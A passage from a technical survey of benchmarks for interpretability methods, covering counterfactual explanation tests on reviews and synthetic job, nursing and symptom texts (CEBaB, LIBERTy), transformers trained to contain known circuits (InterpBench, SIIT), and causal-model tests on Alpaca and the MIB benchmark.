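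Subtracting the first row from the others gives reference effects of (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2) for education and (−0.1, 0, 0.1) for volunteering. Suppose method A doubles both, giving (−0.6, 0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, 0, 0.2), while method B gives (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and (−0.3, 0, 0.3).

The error distance is the mean of three quantities: the Euclidean distance between the estimated and reference effects, the difference between their lengths, and the cosine distance, which is 0 when the two effects point the same way. For education, the reference effect has length √(0.09 + 0.01 + 0.04) = 0.37. Method A's estimate points the same way but is twice as long, so the three quantities are 0.37, 0.37 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. A's error for volunteering is 0.09, so its average error is 0.17. B's errors are 0.10 and 0.19, with an average of 0.14, so B is the better method by this measure.

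Order-faithfulness compares the effects of the two concept changes. The reference effect of education minus that of volunteering is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). For method A the difference is (−0.4, 0.2, 0.2), which has the right sign in all three classes, so A scores 1. For method B it is (0.1, 0.1, −0.2), which has the right sign only in the middle class, so B scores 1/3. Anyone relying on B would wrongly conclude that volunteering does more than education to get this applicant recommended.

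Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, proposed, as a minimum requirement, that a method should rank one change above another exactly when the first has the larger true effect. The requirement suits methods whose scores have no fixed scale. Guessing each sign at random would score about 0.5.

### Restaurant reviews edited by hand

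*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) was the first large benchmark of this kind with natural text, and it relied on people to write the missing counterfactuals. Paid crowdworkers edited 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable. For example, a worker might be given a review that praised the lobster and complained about a rude waiter, and be told to make the service positive and change nothing else. The causal graph has four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise) that each affect the text and can be positive, negative or unmentioned. Editing expanded the collection to 15,089 texts, and other workers rated each text from one to five stars.

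The team then trained networks to predict the star ratings and tested several published explanation methods on them. As a baseline, they searched for another customer's review that appeared to have the desired concept values, and used the network's prediction for that review in place of the missing counterfactual prediction. For BERT, the baseline estimated the size of effects best, with an error of 0.44, against 0.54 for the next best method and 0.67 for random guessing. Only INLP, which removes a concept from the network's activations, did slightly better on direction (0.59 against 0.61). A regression from concept values to predictions did better on Euclidean distance (0.74 against 0.81). Two well-known methods, TCAV and ConceptSHAP, were no better than random on direction. The comparison somewhat favored the baseline, because it used predicted concept labels and the direction of the change,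 which several of the other methods lacked.

A crowdworker's edit is one person's guess at what another person would have written. In 176 cases, two workers made the same edit to the same review, and the ratings in most of these pairs differed by at most one star. One star is a large difference here, since changing noise from negative to positive raises the rating by only 0.72 stars on average. The errors may largely cancel in an average effect, but they make individual effects unreliable.

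Gat and colleagues later had ChatGPT edit the reviews and used the network's response to those edits as the explanation. With a few examples in the prompt, this gave an average error of 0.30, compared with 0.52 for the best method that searched for matching reviews. ChatGPT may have done well partly because it edits text much as crowdworkers do, and crowdworkers' edits were the standard for measuring error.

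### Writing the equations first

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon et al., 2026) avoids the guesswork by defining the process that generates its texts. A causal graph connects the concepts, and each concept has its own equation. The last equation is a large language model (LLM), GPT-4o, which writes the text from the concept values without seeing the graph.

One of their three datasets consists of personal statements by job applicants. Every concept has numbered levels. Gender is 0 for female and 1 for male, for example, and education runs from 0 for high school to 3 for a doctorate. The equation for education is

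education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise

rounded to the nearest level. Education then affects socioeconomic status, work experience, volunteering and certificates, and the applicant's quality depends on education and the last three of these. Gender therefore affects quality only through education. Race enters the equation as a number from 0 (Black) to 3 (Asian), which is crude, but Toker and colleagues do not offer the graph as an accurate picture of the labour market.

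The example below shows how an intervention spreads for a Hispanic woman aged between 33 and 44, whose race and age variables both equal 1. The equations come from the dataset, but the noise values are invented.

| Concept | Noise | As a woman | As a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.4 | 1.2, bachelor's | 1.6, master's |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.2 | 0.9, medium | 1.35, medium |
| Work experience | 0.2 | 1.0, 6–10 years | 1.3, 6–10 years |
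| Volunteering | −0.1 | 0.4, no | 0.6, yes |
| Certificates | 0 | 0.3, no | 0.45, no |
| Quality | 0.4 | 1.0, potential hire | 1.6, recommended |

The counterfactual applicant has a master's degree and volunteers, so the new statement has to mention both. A crowdworker told to change only the gender would have left them out.

The text also needs noise, because two people with the same concept values do not write the same statement. An LLM's usual random choice of words cannot supply it, because nobody could hold those choices fixed between the original and the counterfactual. Toker and colleagues therefore set GPT-4o to always choose the most probable word (deterministic decoding). This alone would produce one bland text for each combination of concepts, so they add two exogenous variables to restore variety. A template is an outline taken from a real text, and a persona is a short sketch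 of an imaginary author, with details such as a motive for choosing the career and a family anecdote. With 1,235 templates and 990 personas, each combination of concepts could in principle yield more than a million statements.

To produce a counterfactual, the program keeps the recorded noise, template and persona, changes one concept, recomputes the concepts that depend on it, and has GPT-4o write the text again. This is Pearl's three-step procedure, with the first step already done because the program stored the noise when it wrote the original.

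The second dataset consists of interviews with nurses, from which a network must predict whether the nurse will experience violence at work. Its graph is adapted from a study of nurses in Minnesota. In the third, patients describe their symptoms in the style of an online forum, and the network must predict whether they have migraine, sinusitis or influenza. Each of the three datasets has between 932 and 1,317 pairs of original and counterfactual texts, and the texts average more than 300 words.

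### Which methods came closest

Toker and colleagues applied the explanation methods to five networks. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5 on 1,500 texts from each dataset, and gave Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o only instructions. All five networks date from 2024 or earlier. The table gives averages over networks and datasets, along with the error for two networks separately.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness | Error on DeBERTa | Error on GPT-4o |
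|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, DeBERTa trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Matching, predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Matching, general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Matching, DeBERTa without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Edits by an LLM | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
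| Erasing the concept (LEACE) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 | – |

The matching methods find existing texts that have the new concept value and otherwise resemble the original, then average over the three closest. They differ in how they measure resemblance. LEACE deletes a concept from the network's activations. Toker and colleagues ran it only on the disease data and the three trained networks, so its averages are not strictly comparable with those of the other methods.

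The winning method measures similarity with a DeBERTa network trained to predict the same label as the networks under study. Its lead is very large on one of those networks, which is also a DeBERTa trained on that label, but only 0.04 on GPT-4o. The method therefore succeeds partly because the network it uses resembles the one it is explaining.

LLM edits, the best method on the restaurant reviews, fell to roughly chance level on order-faithfulness. Toker and colleagues conclude that good scores on human edits had measured skill at imitating human editors. This is plausible, but the new test has its own bias, in favor of matching. GPT-4o wrote both the reference counterfactuals and the texts available for matching, while Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro wrote the edits, so only the edits had to match the style of a different writer. The choice of prompt matters less. In a trial on the job applications,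 a prompt that listed all the concepts had an error of 0.54, slightly better than the 0.57 of the prompt Toker and colleagues adopted.

The result also limits a theorem by Gat and colleagues that explanations from approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. Their proof requires the network's expected prediction for an approximate counterfactual to equal its prediction under the true intervention. An editor who doesn't know the equations can't guarantee this.

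Toker and colleagues think better methods could close the gap between 0.34 and a perfect 0. Some of that gap cannot be closed, because the correct counterfactual depends on noise that the text does not reveal. The applicant in the worked example has a bachelor's degree, which is compatible with any noise value in the education equation from −0.3 up to 0.7. As a man, the applicant would have a master's degree if the noise were at least 0.3 and a bachelor's otherwise. Given the distribution of the noise, the chance of a master's is a little under one half. Even someone who knew every equation and every concept value could not tell which of the two texts is the reference, although this uncertainty averages out when estimating average effects.

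### What else the generating model changes

All of this assumes that GPT-4o makes the changes the equations require and no others. Two of the published pairs show that it does not always do so. In one, a male nurse becomes female, and the equations move the nurse from a psychiatric department to intensive care. The type of nursing licence stays the same, but GPT-4o changes how the nurse came to hold it. The man trained for a higher licence before finding a calling in the lower one, whereas the woman trained for the lower one from the start so that she could begin work quickly. The interviewer also asks the questions in a different order.

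In the other, more important pair, only the applicant's socioeconomic status changes, from low to medium, while schooling and the nine years of experience stay the same. Yet the new statement adds that the applicant has led teams and raised client engagement. If a hiring model scores the new statement higher, the difference may have little to do with social class.

GPT-4o is the last equation of the SCM, so whatever it writes from the changed values is the correct counterfactual by definition. But the effect that the benchmark attributes to socioeconomic status is actually the effect of changing one entry in GPT-4o's instructions, along with everything GPT-4o associates with that entry. A method that isolated the network's response to mentions of social class alone would therefore score lower.

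Deterministic decoding does not prevent this. The same instructions always give the same text, but one different word early on can still change everything after it. An alternative is to keep random word choice and reuse the same random draws for both texts, as *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) does. The paper changed the language model itself rather than its instructions, and found that even changes meant to be minimal altered unrelated parts of the text.

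Reber and colleagues partly correct for the side effects of LLM edits. When GPT-4o rewrites a positive film review as a negative one, it also tends to correct typos, so comparing the rewrite with the original mixes the two changes. They therefore have GPT-4o rewrite the negative version as positive again, and compare the two rewrites, which are both free of typos. This works if the side effects are the same in both directions and contribute separately to the network's output. *LIBERTy* has similar protection because GPT-4o writes both texts in every pair. Neither approach removes a side effect tied to the concept itself, such as GPT-4o crediting applicants with leadership at one social level but not at another.

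Thirteen human annotators checked samples of the texts. They found 94 per cent of the concept values in them, but only 85 per cent in the job applications. They rated the counterfactuals 4.4 out of 5 on whether the same person might have written them in a parallel world. A statement could easily pass that test even if the edit had added team leadership to it. Gat and colleagues filtered the edits used to train their own matching method more strictly, discarding any in which a classifier detected a change to a concept that should have stayed fixed. Such a classifier can only detect changes to concepts in the graph, which does not include leadership. Two pairs cannot show how common the problem is, but they are a reason to treat the reference effects for vague concepts such as social status more cautiously than those for a symptom that is either present or absent.

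### Truth about the data and truth about the network

Toker and colleagues call their counterfactuals "silver" instead of gold because both the process and the texts are synthetic. They argue that this does not harm the benchmark, since an explanation should be faithful to the network whether or not the network has learned anything true about the world. The argument is sound because the SCM determines only which text is the right counterfactual, and the network's response to that text determines the effect an explanation has to match.

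In the disease data, a symptom can affect a model's diagnosis without affecting the disease itself. The graph's arrows run from the disease to its symptoms, so removing a patient's sensitivity to light does not change the disease. A network that diagnoses from symptoms should still respond, and DeBERTa's class probabilities shift by a total of 0.69 on average when this symptom changes. An explanation of DeBERTa that gave light sensitivity zero effect would therefore be wrong, even though the symptom has no effect on the disease. The two effects are closer in the restaurant reviews, where changing the service from negative to positive raises the human rating by 0.98 stars and BERT's predicted rating by 1.42. An explanation of BERT should reproduce the 1.42 figure.

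An explanation of a network can therefore be correct even if the network departs from the SCM. Comparing the network with the SCM separately tests how well the network has learned the process that generated the data. Toker and colleagues do this by summing the absolute changes in the class probabilities and comparing the average with the effect on the true label.

| | True effect | Qwen-2.5 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1 |
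|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence: race | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Violence: gender | 1.27 | 1.31 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Violence: age | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Violence: department | 1.23 | 1.31 | 1.20 | 0.23 |
| Hiring: race | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Hiring: gender | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Hiring: age | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Hiring: experience | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.38 |

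They report that proprietary LLMs respond markedly less to demographic concepts, and suggest that developers trained the models to do so. The low figures for age and gender from GPT-4o, the only proprietary model in the study, fit this claim, but its figure for race in the violence data is the highest of all five networks. Llama, whose weights are public, responds as weakly to a nurse's department as to race, so its low figures there are not specific to demographics.

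General knowledge is a simpler explanation for most of the table. GPT-4o and Llama were not trained on these datasets and could not have known the invented equations, in which, for instance, older nurses face less violence. GPT-4o responds strongly where general knowledge is a good guide, as with the risks of different departments or the value of experience. Even its response to race may be partly a response to department, because race affects department in this SCM and the counterfactual interview often changes both. These figures measure the total effect of a concept, including everything downstream of it, so they cannot show whether a model discriminates on the concept directly.

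None of the reference effects depends on how a network reaches its predictions. LEACE and ConceptSHAP examine activations, but the benchmark grades them only on the outputs they predict. Two networks that gave the same outputs for every text would have the same reference effects, even if they differed inside as much as the two ways of adding three numbers. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) moves somewhat closer to the network by building a causal graph of how an LLM gets from a text to a prediction, rather than of the real world. Its variables are still concepts that the LLM detects in the text, and the method does not assign them to particular activations.

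## Transformers built to contain a known causal model

Many interpretability methods produce claims about what happens inside a network, for example that a few components and their connections, together called a circuit, carry out a certain task. For a network trained in the ordinary way, there is no known correct answer to check these claims against. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that a procedure for checking circuits deserves trust only if it accepts true circuits and rejects false ones, and that nobody knows the true circuits of the networks that matter.

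Researchers had to rely on circuits that people worked out by hand. A popular one is the circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Gupta and colleagues replaced each component's activations with those from another sentence. On average this changed the answer 2.8 per cent of the time for components in the circuit and 0.9 per cent for the others, but some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Replacing the activations of one first-layer component, which the original analysis had not covered, changed almost every answer. When a search method disagrees with a circuit like this, either could be wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by building networks whose mechanism is known in advance.

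### From a program to weights

Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, is a compiler that produces transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer holds a vector for each token (a word or symbol) of its input, and every layer adds to these vectors. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Tracr takes a program written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what heads and MLPs can do, and calculates weights that carry out the program.

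One such program returns, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. As an SCM, it has an inner variable I and an output F at every position k:

I_k = [token k is x],  F_k = (I_1 + … + I_k) / k

For the input x, a, x, c, the values of I are 1, 0, 1, 0, and the output is 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. An MLP in the first layer can compute I, and an attention head in the second layer can compute the running average of I.

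Compiled weights differ greatly from trained ones. Most weights and activations are zero, and the network uses only a small part of its activations for the task. A search method could therefore do well on a compiled network by discarding whatever is zero, which would not help on other networks. Tracr's networks also never represent several features in shared directions, as trained networks are thought to do. Lindner and colleagues compressed the vectors to make the networks more realistic, but components that were entirely zero stayed that way.

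### Training a network to follow a causal model

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced interchange intervention training (IIT), which builds a chosen SCM into an ordinary network as follows:

1. Choose a target causal model, and align each inner variable with a set of activations in the network.
2. Draw a base input and a source input, and pick one inner variable.
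3. Carry out the interchange intervention in the SCM, and use its output as the label.
4. Carry out the matching intervention in the network.
5. Adjust the weights to bring the network's output closer to the label.

IIT reverses DAS by keeping the alignment fixed and learning the weights. Weights that come before the swapped activations receive gradients through both the base run and the source run.

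The paper's smallest example is a network that computes "and" for inputs of 0 and 1:

h1 = 0.45 x1 + 0.05 x2,  h2 = 0.05 x1 + 0.5 x2

The network answers true if h1 + h2 exceeds 1, which is correct for all four inputs. In the target causal model, h1 carries the first input and h2 the second. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 0), copying h1 from the source should therefore give "true and true", which is true. But the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network answers false. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, for an IIA of 81.25 per cent. A single training step raises the two large weights to about 0.50 and 0.55, slightly increases the weight given to each hidden unit, and lowers the threshold to 0.95. The same swap now gives 1.08, and all 32 swaps produce the correct answer.

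The method guarantees perfect IIA if the losses for all pairs of inputs add up to zero, provided that the loss for each swap is never negative and is zero only if the network's answer matches the SCM's. Each loss must then be zero, so every answer matches. Perfect IIA is enough for causal abstraction when the SCM has one inner variable. However, a network can have perfect IIA without zero loss. After its training step, the "and" network passes every swap, but its loss is still above zero because the loss also depends on how far each output is from the label.

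Geiger and colleagues originally wanted networks that generalise better. In their first experiment, each image held four handwritten digits, and the top left digit determined which of the other three the network should report. The test images had certain digits in positions where they never appeared in the training images. Accuracy on the test images was 0 per cent with ordinary training, 90.9 per cent with extra training images made by recombining quarters of existing ones, and 93.9 per cent with interchange intervention training (IIT).

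The second experiment used commands for moving around a grid. IIT raised accuracy from 42 to 66 per cent on unseen combinations of size and shape, but only from 0 to 0.3 per cent when the target lay in a direction missing from training. The third experiment again tested BERT on the logical relations between sentences, and IIT brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100 per cent. Using extra training examples instead made the answers just as accurate but left IIA very low.

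### Keeping the other components out

IIT never swaps activations that are not aligned with a variable, so components outside the intended circuit can still affect the output, which makes the circuit unreliable as an answer key. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes 3x + 2. In one version of the example, three components hold a = 3x, b = x and c = −x, and the output is a + b + c + 2. Only a belongs to the intended circuit. On the input x = 1 the output is 5. Copying a from a run on x = 4 gives 12 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 14, as the SCM predicts, so IIT has no error to correct. But copying b from the same run changes the output from 5 to 8. A search method that reported b as part of the mechanism would be right about the network but would be scored as wrong against the answer key.

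Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) therefore uses three loss terms:

- The interchange loss compares the network's output after swapping an aligned variable with the SCM's output after the same swap.
- The strictness loss compares the network's output after swapping an unaligned component with the correct output for the base.
- The behaviour loss compares the network's output without any swap with the correct output.

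The strictness loss penalises b and c in the example, because swapping either one alone changes the output. The first SIIT networks were trained by swapping one unaligned component at a time, so they could still contain backups, which are components that take over only when another one is disturbed. For later networks, Gupta and colleagues therefore selected each unaligned component with a 50 per cent chance and swapped all the selected ones together.

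Measurements show that the strictness loss was necessary. In networks trained with plain IIT, many components outside the circuit had large effects on the output. In those trained with SIIT, most had no effect, and none in the 16 main models changed the output in more than 9 per cent of swaps.

### What InterpBench contains

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers, each trained with SIIT for one task. Tracr produced the target causal models for 85 of them from 26 programs written by GPT-4 and 59 taken from TracrBench, an existing collection. The last model follows a simplified version of the algorithm proposed for IOI. The tasks include flagging spam keywords, removing repeated tokens and taking the cosine of each number. Layers have up to four attention heads, more than most of the programs need, which leaves unneeded heads that a search method should reject.

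The collection is less varied than its size suggests. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) excluded 48 of the 84 usable tasks that do not involve IOI as duplicates, because their circuits were identical to those of eight others. Tasks as different as cubing a number and taking its cosine can have the same circuit, since one MLP can do either. They also excluded a defective model. When they applied the SIIT recipe to 30 more programs, only 8 gave usable networks. In 21 of the 22 failures, the network did not reproduce its program's behaviour.

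Gupta and colleagues checked how realistic the networks were in two ways, comparing them with ordinary transformers trained on the same tasks. First, they measured how far the distribution of weights diverged from the ordinary network's on the task of computing the fraction of x's, where 0 means identical distributions. The divergence was 6.87 for Tracr and 0.16 for SIIT. They then ran a circuit search on each type of network, disabled everything the search had rejected, and recorded how accuracy changed as the search became more aggressive. Over five tasks, the correlation with the ordinary networks' accuracy changes was 0.57 for Tracr and 0.80 for SIIT. Plain IIT did slightly better on both measures (0.12 and 0.86), though Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support a conclusion. The checks establish that SIIT networks resemble other tiny networks trained for a single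 task, but not that they resemble language models.

### Marking the search methods

The benchmark's first use was to compare five ways of finding circuits. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes each connection that barely affects it. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all connections at once from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. EAP-IG averages gradients over several points to make this estimate more accurate. Subnetwork probing learns which components it can switch off without harming performance, and a second version does the same for connections.

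The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is roughly the chance that a method ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. Tan and colleagues later reran all five methods on 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench. They also measured precision, the share of selected connections that belong to the circuit, and recall, the share of the circuit that a method finds. For both measures, a method could select no more connections than the circuit contains. In the table, the first column of figures comes from Gupta and colleagues and gives the chance that ACDC outscores the method on randomly chosen models. The other columns are medians from Tan and colleagues.

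| Method | ACDC scores higher | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | – | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Earlier comparisons on hand-found circuits could not separate ACDC from subnetwork probing. Using models with known circuits, Gupta and colleagues found a clear difference between ACDC and the version of subnetwork probing that switches off components. They also call ACDC substantially better than the version that switches off connections, but the effect size of 0.54 is barely above an even chance and falls below their own threshold for a small effect. They found no statistically significant difference between ACDC and EAP-IG.

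Even with an AUROC of 0.98, the best methods recover little more than half of the circuit when they can select only as many connections as it contains. This is possible because circuits are small. In a network with 262 connections, 15 of them in the circuit (typical numbers for these models), a method could rank 15 wrong connections first and the 15 right ones next. Its top 15 choices would all be wrong, but each right connection would still outrank 232 of the 247 wrong ones, giving an AUROC of 0.94.

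The ranking of methods also changed between the two comparisons. EAP came last in the first but finished well ahead of both versions of subnetwork probing in the second, which used a different set of models. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in SIIT networks are very small, possibly because training continued until every sampled swap succeeded. They suggest that the small gradients put EAP and subnetwork probing at a disadvantage. If so, the ranking partly reflects how the networks were trained.

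The training may make other methods look better than they are. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced CircuitLasso, which records activations without intervening on them and uses regression to find which components predict which later ones. On InterpBench it was about as accurate as EAP-IG and much faster. According to Gupta and colleagues, the strictness loss makes components outside the circuit constant on the task's inputs. A component that never varies cannot predict anything, so regression will rule it out. In an ordinary network, irrelevant components do vary, and they often correlate with relevant ones.

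Tan and colleagues trained a network on 25 models with known circuits to predict the circuits of 16 others. The network's median AUROC was 0.95, but its precision (0.53) was lower than that of ACDC, EAP or EAP-IG, which analyze each model from scratch.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Nobody can check every pair of inputs, even for networks this small. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until all swaps on a validation set succeeded. That success is strong evidence about swaps of the same kind. For example, if 10,000 randomly drawn swaps all succeed, the true failure rate is very probably below 0.03 per cent. But it is weak evidence about other inputs, as one of Geiger and colleagues' experiments shows. They trained a network on the digit images without the swaps that copy a digit's representation from one position to another. It reached an IIA of 99.5 per cent on the training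 images, but only 16.9 per cent on images containing the digits left out of training.

The strictness loss stops a component outside the circuit from changing the output when its activations come from another input, but the component can still make a constant contribution that the network relies on. Gupta and colleagues tested this by replacing the activations of all such components with their averages at once. Accuracy should hardly have changed if the circuit were the whole mechanism, but it stayed above 90 per cent in only 7 of the 16 models.

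They reply that replacing so many activations puts a network into states it never normally reaches, and that realistic networks would have the same problem. They also note that the worst result depends on a strict tolerance. On the task of computing the fraction of x's, accuracy was 0 per cent when answers had to be within 0.05 of the correct value and 84 per cent when the tolerance was 0.25. But the correct answers all lie between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.25 is large. The safest reading is that the answer key identifies which components carry information that varies with the input, and that the network may also need other components to be present.

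The known causal model is a more reliable guide to where a computation happens than to what is computed there. In the fraction task, everything passes through the first MLP, so copying its activations from a source input should make the network output the source's fractions. Another SCM, in which the inner variable copies the tokens and the next step identifies the x's, predicts the same output for every swap. Both SCMs would therefore produce identical training labels, and a network trained on them could implement either one. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that neither the causal models nor the alignments in their navigation experiment are unique. InterpBench also doesn't specify what happens inside an attention head, since SIIT treats each head as a single unit.

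This matters for Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026). In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, they used the benchmark to test explanations of what components do. They labelled all 163 circuit components in 84 InterpBench models with one of five roles and a short description, both taken from the original programs. Language model agents then examined each component, proposed a role and ran experiments to test it. The best agent chose the right role 79 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for always choosing the most common one. The best score for descriptions was 0.59 out of 1. For the fraction task, the answer key lists the first MLP as an indicator of x's. An agent that found a copy of the tokens there would lose marks, even though the training would have allowed it.

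### From planted mechanisms to learned ones

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models are very small and perform one task each, and *MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark for interpretability methods, describes the tasks as relatively simple because people designed the circuits by hand. Gupta and colleagues argue that this simplicity makes the benchmark a useful minimum test, because a method that cannot find the circuit here will not give faithful results on the largest language models. This would follow if planted circuits were easier to find in every respect. The unusually small gradients give reason to doubt that, because a gradient-based method might fail on SIIT networks and still work on ordinary ones. Success on the benchmark is even weaker evidence about how a method will perform on a language model, which uses the same components for many tasks and has not been trained to stop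 irrelevant components from affecting its output.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared the two settings directly, using ten InterpBench models and four tasks in pretrained language models for which people had worked out circuits. They studied faithfulness, the usual score when there is no answer key. It measures how closely a network's output matches its normal output when activations from elsewhere replace everything outside the circuit. For pairs of equally large circuits, they counted how often faithfulness favoured the one that reproduced fewer of the network's answers on new prompts. With replacements taken from other prompts, this happened in the following percentages of pairs:

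| Circuits found by | InterpBench | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 2.5 | 24.4 |
| EAP | 7.2 | 15.9 |
| ACDC | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 16.2 | 13.2 |
| All four | 8.7 | 18.0 |

If tested only on InterpBench, faithfulness would have seemed most reliable for choosing among EAP-IG's circuits, which is where it did worst on pretrained models. The contrast arose partly because nearly all of EAP-IG's circuits on InterpBench reproduced every answer, so many pairs were tied and could not be put in the wrong order. Most of the errors were also small, with an average loss of less than two percentage points of agreement for every method in both settings. Replacing activations with zeros raised the overall error rates to 28.9 and 41.2 per cent.

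The same experiment shows why reproducing a network's answers cannot replace ground truth as a test of a circuit. On nine of the ten InterpBench models, EAP-IG's circuits agreed with the network more often than planted circuits of the same size did. The planted circuits were at a disadvantage because Geng and colleagues had to include every outgoing connection of each component, needed or not. Still, anyone choosing by behaviour alone would usually have preferred a circuit other than the planted one.

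Khan and colleagues also tested their agents on a natural circuit that Meta's language model Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. The agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of the circuit's 10 components, which suggests that skill on planted circuits carries over to at least one learned circuit. But the circuit comes from an earlier analysis of the model, so the agent's explanations were again judged against an interpretation that could be mistaken.

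## Causal models proposed for pretrained language models

InterpBench trained its networks to carry out specified computations, so what they compute is known. Pretrained language models aren't trained this way, so the target causal model for one of them is a guess based on its behavior.

### Four guesses about a price check

*Interpretability at Scale*, a 2023 paper by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, reported one of the first such tests on a large model, Alpaca. Alpaca is a 7-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA that Stanford researchers trained to follow instructions. Wu's team told it to say yes only if something cost between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave it a price. Alpaca answered 85 per cent of these prompts correctly.

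The researchers proposed four SCMs, each of which gives the right answer to every prompt:

- The left-boundary model has one inner variable, L = [price ≥ lower bound], and leaves the upper bound to the last step.
- The two-boundary model adds R = [price ≤ upper bound] and answers yes if L and R are both True.
- The midpoint model computes M, the amount halfway between the bounds, and answers yes if the price is no further from M than half the distance between the bounds.
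- The bracket model passes both bounds on as a single variable B and compares the price with B in the last step.

A single swap can distinguish them. Suppose the base question is whether 5.00 lies between 2.00 and 6.00 (yes), and the source question is whether 3.00 lies between 4.00 and 8.00. The source price is below its range, so L is False in the source, and copying L into the base changes the answer to no. Copying M instead moves the midpoint to 6.00. The base price is 1.00 from that midpoint, within the 2.00 allowed, so the answer stays yes. Copying B also keeps the answer at yes, since 5.00 lies between 4.00 and 8.00.

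Wu and colleagues searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers with Boundless DAS, the version of DAS that learns how many coordinates to use for each variable. The last column gives the approximate score when a random rotation replaced the learned one.

| Target causal model | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Two boundaries | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint | 0.70 | 0.60 |
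| Bracket | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The boundary models fit far better, especially relative to their baselines. Marginalising R out of the two-boundary model produces the left-boundary model, so the two are not separate discoveries. The alignments also worked on new prompts. One learned with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 scored 0.95 with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51, and the two-boundary alignment still reached 0.83 when the prompt asked for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca had answered wrongly, IIA was 0.71, which suggests that Alpaca often used the same mechanism and went wrong later.

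The evidence against the other two models is weaker because the search covered the prompt only from the price onwards, and the bounds come earlier. A network could store the midpoint or the bracket at the earlier positions and look it up through attention when it reaches the price. Swapping activations at the later positions would leave the stored value unchanged, so the correct model would get a low score.

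### A benchmark with two tracks

The Alpaca study used one method to choose between several SCMs. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, instead fixes one SCM for each task and compares methods by how well they find its variables. It uses GPT-2 small and three larger models from 2024 (Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1), the largest of which has 8 billion weights. *MIB* generally studies a network on a task only if the network performs that task well.

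One of the benchmark's two tracks concerns circuits and needs no SCM. A method ranks the network's connections by importance. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1 per cent, then progressively more, and each time replaces everything else with activations from a counterfactual prompt. It then computes

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m measures how strongly the output favours the right answer over the counterfactual prompt's answer. N is the whole network, C the circuit, and ∅ the network with everything replaced. A circuit with f = 1 has the same preference as the whole network. One score is the area under the curve of f against circuit size, which rewards circuits that perform the task well. The other is the area between that curve and 1, which rewards circuits that match the network for better or worse, so 0 is best.

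EAP-IG did best on average. For IOI in GPT-2, the distance between its circuit's behaviour and the network's, a measure of faithfulness, was 0.03, against 0.75 for a random ranking. Patching each connection separately, which measures effects exactly instead of estimating them, did slightly better there (0.02). But on an extra network that the team had trained to contain a known IOI circuit, this method had an AUROC of 0.28, well below chance. The team suggests this is because the method is slow and was run on too few examples.

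The other track does use SCMs. For each variable, a method must supply an alignment map for some layer and specify which of the map's output coordinates carry the variable. The benchmark swaps those coordinates between prompts and, except on IOI, scores the result by IIA. It discards prompts that the network answers wrongly, so the network's ordinary mistakes do not lower the score as they did for Alpaca.

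### Multiple choice and addition

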